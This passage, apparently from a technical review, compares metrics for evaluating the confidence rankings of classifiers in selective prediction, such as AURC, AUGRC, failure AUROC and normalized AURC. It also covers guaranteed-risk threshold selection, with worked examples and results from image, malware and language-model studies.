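- *Monotonicity.* It improves whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same.
- *Ranking interpretability.* It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the oracle ordering.
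- *Flexibility in the confidence score.* It works with any score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier's own output.
- *Flexibility in the error.* It works with other losses than right or wrong, for instance where some classes are rare or where a system labels every pixel of an image.

In their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC leaves out accuracy and applies only to answers that are simply right or wrong. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, depends on calibration as well as ranking, so it can get worse when the ranking improves. AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability.

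The verdict on AURC depends on how one measures ranking. Traub and colleagues use failure AUROC, which weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally. AURC improves whenever a wrong answer becomes right and the order stays the same, or a wrong answer swaps places with a right one ranked below it. For a fixed number of errors, AURC can disagree with failure AUROC only if some errors move up the ranking while others move down. Someone who thinks the most confident errors do the most harm would want a metric to disagree with failure AUROC in such cases. The requirements therefore don't settle how much a confident error should count, which is the main dispute.

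### The weight of a confident error

For a given error, let $G$ be the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than the error's. An error with $G=0.99$ is in the top 1% of answers by confidence, and one with $G=0.5$ is in the middle. The system accepts the error at every coverage $c$ above $1-G$.

In AUGRC, the error adds the same amount at each of these coverages. In AURC, it adds an amount proportional to $1/c$, because selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers. The weights are therefore

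$$w_{\text{AUGRC}}=\int_{1-G}^{1}dc=G,\qquad w_{\text{AURC}}=\int_{1-G}^{1}\frac{dc}{c}=-\ln(1-G).$$

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) proved the result for AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* and showed that the weights in AURC average one over all inputs. The weights in AUGRC average one half.

| Share of inputs with no higher confidence, $G$ | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
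|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

An error at $G=0.99$ counts 6.6 times as much as one at $G=0.5$ in AURC, but only twice as much in AUGRC. The factor of two arises because the system accepts the first error at 99% of coverages and the second at 50%. The ratio is larger in AURC because the system accepts few answers at low coverage, so one mistake there is a large share of them.

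The weight AURC gives an error grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1. With 10,000 test images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 0.00098 to AURC. DeepGamblers had an AURC of 0.00539 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in FD-Shifts, so one such error would make up nearly a fifth of the total. The same error adds 0.0001 to AUGRC, or about 2% of DeepGamblers' 0.0044.

The two metrics also weight coverages differently. As Franc and colleagues pointed out, AURC is the expected selective risk when an operator is equally likely to choose any coverage. Twice the AUGRC is the expected selective risk when the probability of choosing a coverage is proportional to the coverage itself, which puts three quarters of the weight on coverages above 50%. The claim that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging therefore seems too strong, since both metrics average it, with different weights.

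### Three systems with the same AUGRC

Suppose systems B and C answer the same ten questions as system A. Each makes three mistakes, but at different places in its ranking.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong answers | 3, 7, 10 | 1, 9, 10 | 5, 7, 8 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| AURC | 0.201 | 0.324 | 0.166 |
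| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The AUGRC is the same because the places of the wrong answers add up to 20 in every system. Turning A into B moves one error up from place 3 to place 1 and another down from place 7 to place 9. These moves cancel out in AUGRC, but in AURC the first adds 0.150 and the second subtracts only 0.027.

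System B shows why Traub and colleagues distrust AURC. Its AURC is worse than the 0.30 expected from a random ordering, even though rejecting its two least confident answers removes two of its three errors. An operator who wants answers to 80% of the questions should choose B, even though it has the worst AURC of the three systems.

AURC can even be better for a system that is worse in both accuracy and failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues construct such a case with 20 predictions, but ten are enough. A system D that is wrong at places 4, 6, 7 and 8 has an accuracy of 60% and a failure AUROC of 0.625, both lower than B's. Yet its AURC is 0.256, better than B's 0.324. D's selective risk is lower than B's only up to 30% coverage. It is higher from 60% coverage onwards, and at 80% half of D's accepted answers are wrong. AUGRC is better for B, at 0.115 compared with 0.170 for D.

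But the systems' identical AUGRC values don't reflect a difference that some operators need to know about. System C makes no mistakes among its first four answers, so it is the best choice at 40% coverage. At 80% it is the worst, because its first eight answers include all three errors. C's low AURC would therefore mislead anyone who needs high coverage.

### Changed rankings and mislabelled images

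Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters on real data by comparing 13 confidence scores on the six image collections of FD-Shifts. They ranked the scores on 500 bootstrap samples of each test set (random samples of the same size as the set, with repeats allowed) and averaged the ranks. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the six collections. The rankings were stable across the samples under both metrics, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the changes.

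Some of the changes in rank reflect very small differences, however. On ordinary BREEDS images, the entropy score with Monte Carlo dropout fell from fourth place to ninth when the researchers switched to AUGRC, but the scores in fourth to ninth place all had AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00698. An operator would hardly notice which of them was in use. The experiment shows that the choice of metric can determine which method ranks first, but using that method may bring little practical benefit.

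The CIFAR-10 pair shows that a few images can determine which method ranks higher. DeepGamblers was the better of the two methods, but the entropy score with Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. DeepGamblers made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, all within the most confident 27% of its answers. Traub and colleagues looked at the images behind both methods' most confident errors and found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. Under AUGRC, DeepGamblers moved from eighth to third and the dropout score from fifth to seventh.

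If a label is wrong, the classifier's answer may well be right, in which case AURC gives its heaviest penalty to a correct answer. If the picture is ambiguous, though, the confidence score really is too high. Traub and colleagues say that AURC may amplify the influence of label noise, but they don't measure how much wrong labels and ambiguous pictures each contribute. Researchers who prefer AURC could reduce the problem by checking the labels of the most confident errors by hand, since there are few of them.

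Label noise could also cause problems in training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with estimates of AURC as part of the training loss, which lowered AURC on CIFAR test images compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This kind of loss gives a mislabelled training image one of the largest weights if the classifier is confident about it.

### Why a malware study kept E-AURC

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, decided against using AUGRC as a main metric. Their framework, AURORA, tests whether malware detectors' confidence scores are reliable. They applied it to 16 combinations of detector and score on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and measured ranking with E-AURC. In this setting, a confident error is an app that passes without an analyst's review, and a somewhat stricter threshold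 won't catch it. Herzog and colleagues wanted a metric that emphasises such errors, but AUGRC gives them less weight.

One example is DRMD, a malware detector trained by reinforcement learning. It had the highest F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms. But 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8.1% of a random selection. At 10% coverage, its selective risk was 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for DeepDrebin, a simpler neural network. DRMD's E-AURC was 0.87 points worse than DeepDrebin's (with the areas multiplied by 100), but the gap in AUGRC was only 0.26 points.

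That contrast overstates the difference between the metrics. The weights in AUGRC are half as large on average, so a fairer figure for the second gap would be about 0.52. AUGRC also includes the effect of accuracy, most of which E-AURC subtracts. Across all 16 combinations, the two metrics gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order).

The malware results do show that a few bad labels cannot always explain confident errors. CADE, another of the detectors, has a score based on an app's distance from typical training examples, on the assumption that errors lie far from them, but many errors were close. With this score, 16.8% of the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, and selective risk stayed above the random level up to about 35% coverage. A handful of mislabelled apps could hardly keep risk that high over so much of the coverage range. The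 dataset also leaves out apps that exactly one antivirus product had flagged, whose labels would be doubtful.

AURORA's deployment test fits AUGRC better than this argument suggests. The target is to send 400 apps a month to analysts, about 12% of arrivals, and let the detector decide on the other 88%. At that coverage, errors at the top and in the middle of the ranking both get through, and their rank doesn't affect how much harm they do. E-AURC's heavier weight on top-ranked errors is more useful for showing that a score is badly wrong on the most confident predictions than for estimating how many errors this deployment would let through.

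### Which deployments favour which weighting

AURC is the better guide when a system will answer only the clearest cases. Suppose a clinic lets software clear the tenth of scans on which the software is most confident, and radiologists read the rest. The software's errors can get through only in that tenth, so the patients whose scans it clears need a low error rate within that group. System C would suit this clinic much better than system B.

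AUGRC is the better metric when a system will answer most cases and refer a small share to people, or when an organisation wants to limit the total number of silent failures but hasn't chosen a threshold. It is also safer when the labels are unreliable. If the operator can rule out some coverages in advance, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, which uses only the relevant part of the curve.

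An operator who already knows the acceptable error rate may not need an area metric. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of selective prediction, calls AURC a convenient summary but says coverage at the required risk can be more relevant to deployment. If some errors are worse than others, neither area is enough. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that metrics based only on the order of right and wrong answers can't reflect those differences.

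AUGRC hasn't replaced the older metrics. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary metric, and *Better than Average* (2026) uses E-AURC for image segmentation, while Kuboyama uses AUGRC. When answers are simply right or wrong, readers can often calculate AUGRC from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. AURC requires knowing where each error falls in the confidence ranking, so it can separate systems A, B and C.

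## The case for measuring ranking separately from accuracy

AURC and AUGRC both improve when a model is right more often. Galil and colleagues think this is a problem when the goal is to judge how well a model's confidence identifies its errors. That depends only on how the confidence score ranks right answers relative to wrong ones, so a model that is often wrong can do better than one that is nearly always right. To compare models of unequal accuracy, they want a measure that leaves accuracy out.

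Two stock-market models show why ranking should be measured separately from accuracy. The accurate model has a constant confidence of 0.95, so its confidence can't be used to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. The well-ranked model has a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

| | Accurate model | Well-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
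| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 |

Galil and colleagues give the well-ranked model an AURC of 0.12. But its ordering is the oracle ordering, which has an AURC of $0.6+0.4\ln 0.4$, or 0.23, at a 60% error rate. With either value, failure AUROC is the only measure in the table on which this model scores better.

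The well-ranked model's poor calibration is easy to repair by replacing its scores of 0.6 with 1 and its scores of 0.4 with 0. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, restate the general result that a score that perfectly separates right from wrong answers can also be used to reduce calibration error. The accurate model's ranking can't be repaired in a similar way, because its constant score contains no information about which answers are wrong.

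### Which model a user should want

The well-ranked model makes no mistakes up to 40% coverage, while the accurate model has a 5% error rate at every coverage. Every answer the well-ranked model adds beyond 40% coverage is wrong, so its selective risk is higher than the accurate model's from about 42% onwards.

The accurate model is still the better choice for many investors. Out of 100 stocks, it predicts 95 correctly and 5 incorrectly, while the well-ranked model gives 40 correct predictions that the investor can trust. If each correct prediction earns one unit, the well-ranked model earns more only if each wrong prediction loses more than 11 units. Galil and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate model offers many more opportunities, and say that ranking is no use to a weather forecaster who has to give a forecast every day and needs calibrated probabilities instead.

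The example shows that a single combined number can hide a perfect ranking, but not that the well-ranked model is better. The number can also hide what to fix in each model, which is the confidence score in the accurate model and the predictions in the well-ranked one.

### Failure AUROC, E-AURC and normalized AURC

Let $\kappa^+$ be the confidence score of a randomly drawn right answer and $\kappa^-$ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. With the treatment of ties that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) spells out,

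$$\text{failure AUROC}=P(\kappa^+>\kappa^-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\kappa^+=\kappa^-).$$

System A has 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 14 of them, so System A's failure AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. The accurate stock-market model gets 0.5 because each tie counts as half. Under the strict inequality in Galil and colleagues' own written definition, it would get zero.

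Failure AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy. If a researcher copied every wrong answer in a test set ten times, accuracy would fall but failure AUROC would stay the same. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the confidence scores, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for language models, whose stated confidence is often badly scaled. Psychologists have long used an equivalent measure for people's confidence in their own answers. Galil and colleagues report that people's values tend to lie between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for ImageNet classifiers, though they call the comparison somewhat unfair because the tasks differ.

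E-AURC, which subtracts the oracle's AURC from the system's, was an earlier attempt to take accuracy out. It works for perfect rankings, which always get zero, but not for imperfect ones. A score with no information has an AURC equal to the error rate. Subtracting the oracle's AURC at accuracy $a$ leaves an E-AURC of

$$-a\ln a .$$

Galil and colleagues compare two models with constant confidence, one with 80% accuracy and one with 20%. Neither can rank its answers, yet their E-AURCs are about 0.18 and 0.32. The E-AURC of an uninformative score is highest at 37% accuracy and falls on either side, so a more accurate model doesn't always get a better E-AURC. Researchers still use E-AURC to adjust for differences in error rate, as in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026). This is harmless when they compare several scores for the same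 answers, because they subtract the same amount from each score's AURC.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, remove the problem by dividing E-AURC by the value that a random ordering would get:

$$\text{normalized AURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{\text{error rate}-\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

The oracle ordering now scores 0 and a random ordering averages 1, whatever the accuracy. System A scores 0.58, and both of Galil and colleagues' constant-confidence models score 1.

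Applying the same normalization to AUGRC gives exactly $2(1-\text{failure AUROC})$. Failure AUROC is therefore AUGRC with accuracy taken out, as normalized AURC is for AURC, and the two differ in how much weight they give a confident error, just as AUGRC and AURC do. Systems A, B and C all have a failure AUROC of 0.67, but their normalized AURCs are 0.58, 1.10 and 0.43. Cattelan and Silva prefer normalized AURC because tuning a score to improve failure AUROC may make AURC worse.

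### When failure AUROC favours the worse curve

Leaving accuracy out can make comparisons between different classifiers misleading, since each one is tested on its own errors. Galil and colleagues discuss an extreme case that Ding and colleagues constructed in 2019. It starts with a classifier and changes its least confident right answers into wrong ones, one at a time, leaving the confidence scores unchanged. Failure AUROC can rise even as accuracy falls.

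If we change system A's correct answers to wrong ones until only its two most confident answers are right, its failure AUROC rises from 0.67 to 1. But its accuracy falls from 70% to 20%, its selective risk at half coverage rises from 20% to 60%, and its risk is no lower than before at any coverage. Normalized AURC has the same weakness, and here it drops to zero, its best possible value.

Galil and colleagues reply that the case is artificial, because a real classifier that changed its answer would change its confidence too. They also argue that the final classifier is an improvement, because it perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The second argument doesn't work if the operator can choose a threshold. An operator of the original system A could accept only the first two answers and get the same two right answers with no errors, so making the other answers worse has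 no benefit.

Their evidence from real classifiers is more persuasive. Across the 523 they tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest failure AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Less accurate classifiers evidently don't generally get a higher failure AUROC, although the metric can still put two particular classifiers in the wrong order. Reporting AURC as well guards against that, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports both for chest X-rays.

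Some researchers think that failure AUROC doesn't remove enough of the effect of ability. If a task is easy for a model, its right answers tend to have strong evidence behind them, so even a mediocre use of that evidence can separate them from errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore recommends a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) replaced that measure after finding that differences between language models reflected a failure of one of the measure's assumptions. The least accurate model scored best on the replacement, which is based on how much information confidence carries about correctness.

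### The study of 523 ImageNet classifiers

In a 2023 paper, Galil and colleagues compared pretrained classifiers from two public repositories, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. Failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. A group of vision transformers did best on both ranking and calibration. One of them could answer 47% of the test images with 99% accuracy.

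Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, its teacher, helped more than any other training method. It nearly always improved failure AUROC compared with the same design trained without it, even when the teacher's own ranking was much worse. The researchers couldn't explain why. They also couldn't explain why the best transformers did so well, because others with similar designs and training data did much worse.

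Accuracy and ranking were almost unrelated over the whole collection, but not within families of similar classifiers:

| Family | Classifiers | Rank correlation of accuracy and failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (the group that did best) | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| ResNet | 33 | -0.28 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | -0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | -0.70 |

Upgrading from a small EfficientNetV2 to a more accurate one would therefore usually have made the ranking worse, and AURC alone might not have shown this.

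Monte Carlo dropout did worse here than in FD-Shifts. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it lowered failure AUROC from 0.868 to 0.850 and left accuracy practically unchanged, so no gain in accuracy offset the poorer ranking. Some of the drop may come from the choice of score, because Galil and colleagues used entropy with dropout and maximum softmax probability without it.

### Repairing broken confidence scores

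EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst ranking of all, although it was one of the more accurate classifiers. Cattelan and Silva asked whether the network lacked information about its errors or whether maximum softmax probability was a poor way to extract it. They kept the answers of 84 ImageNet classifiers unchanged and computed new confidence scores from the logits, which are the raw outputs before the softmax step. They tuned the scores on 5,000 images and tested them on 45,000 others, repeating this for ten random splits.

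Their best method subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit $z_k$, divides by a measure of the overall size of the results, and takes the largest:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\max_k z_k-\bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}} .$$

The only number to tune is $p$. The operator keeps the maximum softmax probability as the score if no value of $p$ improves on it. The table gives normalized AURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and, for contrast, VGG16.

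| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest logit minus second-largest | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalized largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The new score reduced EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalized AURC by about 62%. The classifier's accepted answers had never been more than 95% accurate, but with the new score they were 98% accurate at 55% coverage. None of the methods improved VGG16. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to tune the best method. The sample deliberately included some classifiers that Galil and colleagues had singled out, so the proportion that improve may be lower among other classifiers.

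After the repair, accuracy almost completely determined which classifiers had the best AURC, and the apparent trade-off between accuracy and ranking disappeared. The 2023 study's rankings therefore describe classifiers together with one particular score, and a network with a poor failure AUROC may still contain better information about its errors. The result also weakens the practical case for measuring ranking separately, since accuracy alone is nearly enough to choose among repaired classifiers. But measuring ranking is still necessary to find out which classifiers need repair.

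Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause, but their experiments pointed to underconfidence. They suspected training methods that use soft labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give most of the probability to the true class and spread a little over all the others. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, confirmed that label smoothing consistently worsens the ranking on large tasks. They traced the problem to training, where label smoothing pushes the largest logit down more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. This makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence. Normalizing the logits recovers much of the lost ranking performance.

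### How temperature scaling changes the ranking

Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking for Galil and colleagues but not for Rabanser and Papernot, and both results are possible. The method divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax step. If $d_j$ is the margin by which the winning class's logit exceeds that of rival class $j$, the maximum softmax probability becomes

$$\kappa_T(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} .$$

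Suppose one input has a single rival class at margin 1, and another has ten rival classes at margin 3. All other classes score too low to matter.

| | One rival at margin 1 | Ten rivals at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at $T=1$ | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Confidence at $T=0.5$ | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Lowering the temperature reverses the order of the two inputs at $T=2/\ln 10$, or about 0.87, and the order stays reversed at every lower temperature. At the higher temperature, ten weak rivals together have more probability than one strong rival. Lowering the temperature shrinks the weak rivals' share much faster, so the strongest rival matters most. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example in which three images have a different order at each of three temperatures. The order cannot reverse with only two classes, because each input then has a single rival.

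*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains an earlier version of Rabanser and Papernot's argument, held that order-preserving calibration cannot reduce the gap to the oracle. The later paper accepts that temperature scaling can reorder inputs, but argues that this affects a vanishingly small share of them because two inputs tie only if their logits are finely tuned. This argument is too strong, because to swap order, two inputs only need to tie at some temperature between the old one and the new one, not exactly at the new one.

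Temperature scaling can improve or worsen the ranking, depending on the classifier. Galil and colleagues found that ranking tended to improve when the temperature chosen for calibration was below 1 and to get worse when it was above 1. A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, which fits Cattelan and Silva's diagnosis. Rabanser and Papernot trained their baseline networks with the standard loss and no label smoothing. Such networks are more often overconfident, so they had less to gain from temperature scaling. The tuning objective also matters. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing the temperature to minimize AURC improved the ranking almost three times as much as choosing it for calibration.

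### What makes up the gap to the oracle

Rabanser and Papernot define the gap $\Delta(c)$ as the accuracy of the oracle's accepted answers at coverage $c$ minus the accuracy of the system's. Averaged over all coverages, this is E-AURC. They bound it by five terms:

$$\Delta(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{noise}}+\varepsilon_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}+\varepsilon_{\text{other}} .$$

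- *Label noise* is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- *Model limits* are the extra errors that the actual classifier makes on those inputs.
- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with the equally large group on which the classifier is most likely to be right.
- *Sampling error* comes from the finite test set and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.
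- *Other causes* are mainly distribution shift and imperfect training.

The definition of model limits here follows the paper's description because the paper's printed formula doesn't match it. Suppose a model always answers "yes" and the true answer is "yes" 30% of the time, whatever the input. The printed formula gives a model error of zero and an upper bound of 0.3 on the gap for a large test set, but the gap at 30% coverage is 0.7.

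Even with that correction, the terms are not shares of the gap, because label noise and model limits alone add up to the whole error rate among accepted answers, which is at least as large as the gap. The gap splits exactly into two parts, the ranking error and the distance between the oracle and the best score computable from the inputs. For a model that predicts coin flips, the ranking error is zero and the second part is the entire gap.

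The experiments are more useful than the bound, because they change one source of error at a time:

- *Label noise.* The gap was larger for CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed about.
- *Model limits.* On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, a small network had a larger gap than two deeper ones.
- *Ranking.* Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than temperature scaling or a special training method.
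- *Distribution shift.* The gap grew as the researchers corrupted the test images more strongly.

They also trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network predicted the errors considerably better than the softmax score did, with or without temperature scaling. As with the repaired ImageNet classifiers, this suggests that the classifier contained information about its errors that the softmax score did not capture.

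A smaller set of experiments tested Gemma 3, a family of language models Google released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions. On the quarter of questions with the noisiest answers, the 4-billion-parameter model had an E-AURC of 0.316. Random ordering has an expected E-AURC of at most 0.37, so the model's confidence ranked those answers little better than chance. On the easiest quarter, its E-AURC was 0.018.

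Rabanser and Papernot also compared this model with a 12-billion-parameter version on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (questions on many subjects). They concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last row of the table shows normalized AURC, calculated by dividing their E-AURCs by $-a\ln a$.

| | ARC-Challenge, 4B | ARC-Challenge, 12B | MMLU, 4B | MMLU, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
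| Accuracy | 56.2% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| E-AURC | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The larger model's E-AURC is about a fifth lower on both tests, but its normalized AURC is no better on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse on MMLU. Its E-AURC is lower because it answers more questions correctly, and its confidence is no better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers.

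## The case for testing one threshold with an error guarantee

An operator runs a system at one threshold at a time, so most of the risk-coverage curve describes settings that nobody will use. Some researchers therefore start from the operator's limit on errors and ask how many cases the system can answer without exceeding it. They also want evidence that the system will stay within that limit on new cases as well as on the test set.

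### Coverage at fixed risk and risk at fixed coverage

Coverage at fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a limit $r^*$:

$$\max_\theta\,\{\phi(\theta) : R(\theta)\le r^*\}.$$

Risk at fixed coverage is the selective risk at the threshold that gives a required coverage. A hospital whose radiologists have time to read only a fifth of the scans needs to know the risk at 80% coverage. If the hospital has an agreed error limit instead, it needs to know coverage at fixed risk.

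Systems A, B and C have the same accuracy, failure AUROC and AUGRC, but the limit determines which of them can answer the most questions:

| Limit on selective risk | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% coverage | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same applies to the crossing ImageNet curves that Galil and colleagues plotted. An operator who needs more than 95% of accepted answers to be right can use ViT-B/32-SAM for about half of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL has a better AURC, but it would give this operator no usable answers unless Cattelan and Silva's score replaced the softmax score.

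These measures require someone to know the limit. Galil and colleagues say that requirements are often unknown or change over time, and that an operator who knows only a range of coverages can average selective risk over that range. Small changes in the limit can also cause large changes in coverage. For example, raising the limit from 22% to 23% increases system A's coverage from 60% to 90%. Large test sets reduce such jumps, but coverage is still sensitive to the exact limit when the curve is flat.

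### The guaranteed-risk algorithm

An operator could simply read a threshold off the test curve, but the error rate there is likely to be too optimistic. It depends on a finite sample, and the operator has picked the threshold because it looked good on that sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that allows for both problems. The operator chooses a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$, and the algorithm looks for a threshold $\hat\theta$ with

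$$P\big(R(\hat\theta)>r^*\big)<\delta .$$

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases for choosing the threshold. (The name has nothing to do with whether the confidence scores are calibrated.) The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take $m$ labelled cases from the population that the system will serve, and sort them by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
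3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta' .$$

4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. If not, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, until about $\log_2 m$ thresholds have had their turn.
5. Return the last threshold together with its bound.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were above the solution, that probability would be less than $\delta'$. This bound is exact for a threshold fixed in advance, but each extra threshold adds another chance that a lucky sample will make the error rate look too low. The algorithm therefore sets $\delta'=\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$. With 25,000 cases it tries 15 thresholds and allows each a fifteenth of the total failure probability $\delta$.

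The operator still has to check the returned bound against the target, because the bound can exceed it if the confidence score ranks answers badly. The proof assumes that every threshold is fixed in advance, but the search chooses later thresholds based on earlier results. This mismatch does no harm if errors become steadily more common as confidence falls, but they don't always. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to fix a list of thresholds beforehand and divide $\delta$ by the length of the list. The other is to choose a threshold on one set of cases and certify it on another, which requires no correction.

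Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on ImageNet with the convolutional network ResNet-50, using about 25,000 images each for calibration and testing. In their main result, an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2% and $\delta=0.001$, the network answered 59.35% of the test images, with an error rate of 1.89%. When only the best guess counted, it answered 25.85% at the same target.

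The published calibration figures don't fully support the claim, at 99.9% confidence, that the error rate is at most 2%. At the chosen threshold, the network accepted about 14,850 calibration images and misclassified about 269 of them (1.81%). With these counts and $\delta'=0.001/15$, the equation gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, not the 2.0% in the paper. The threshold may well be good enough, since the error rate on the test images was below the target.

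### How many cases a guarantee takes

If the accepted cases contain no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta'$. Certifying an error rate below $b$ then takes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta'}{\ln(1-b)}$$

accepted cases. At 95% confidence, with the threshold fixed in advance, the numbers are:

| Error rate to certify | Accepted cases, all of them right |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
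| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The required number is roughly three divided by the error rate. By the same arithmetic, system A getting its two most confident answers right shows only that its error rate for answers that confident is below 78%.

These numbers are minimums. One error among the accepted cases raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Correcting for ten thresholds raises the requirement from 299 to 528 even with no errors. Rejected cases don't count towards the total, so a system with 25% coverage needs about 1,200 inputs to get 299 accepted cases. If the threshold is already fixed, though, the operator only has to label the accepted cases.

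A system can also meet the limit and fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and an operator who wants a good chance of certifying such a system for a 1% limit needs a much larger sample.

### Language-model answers and molecules

Three 2026 papers apply guarantees of this kind to language models and chemistry. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) tests seven older open models on question answering. It samples ten answers to each question and treats low disagreement in meaning as high confidence. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a model solve mathematics problems again and accepts an answer if enough of the new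 solutions agree with it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2017 algorithm to identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments.

| Study and task | Error rate without rejection | Target risk | Achieved risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | 4.3% | 1.5% | below target on all 15 splits | 76.1% |
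| Dong and Shinnou, TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 5% | 4.0% | 62.1% |
| Dong and Shinnou, TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 5% | 4.2% | 71.6% |
| Dong and Shinnou, TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 5% | 3.8% | 23.8% |
| Jürgens and colleagues, true molecule in a list of 20 | 52.4% | 50% | below target | up to 87% |

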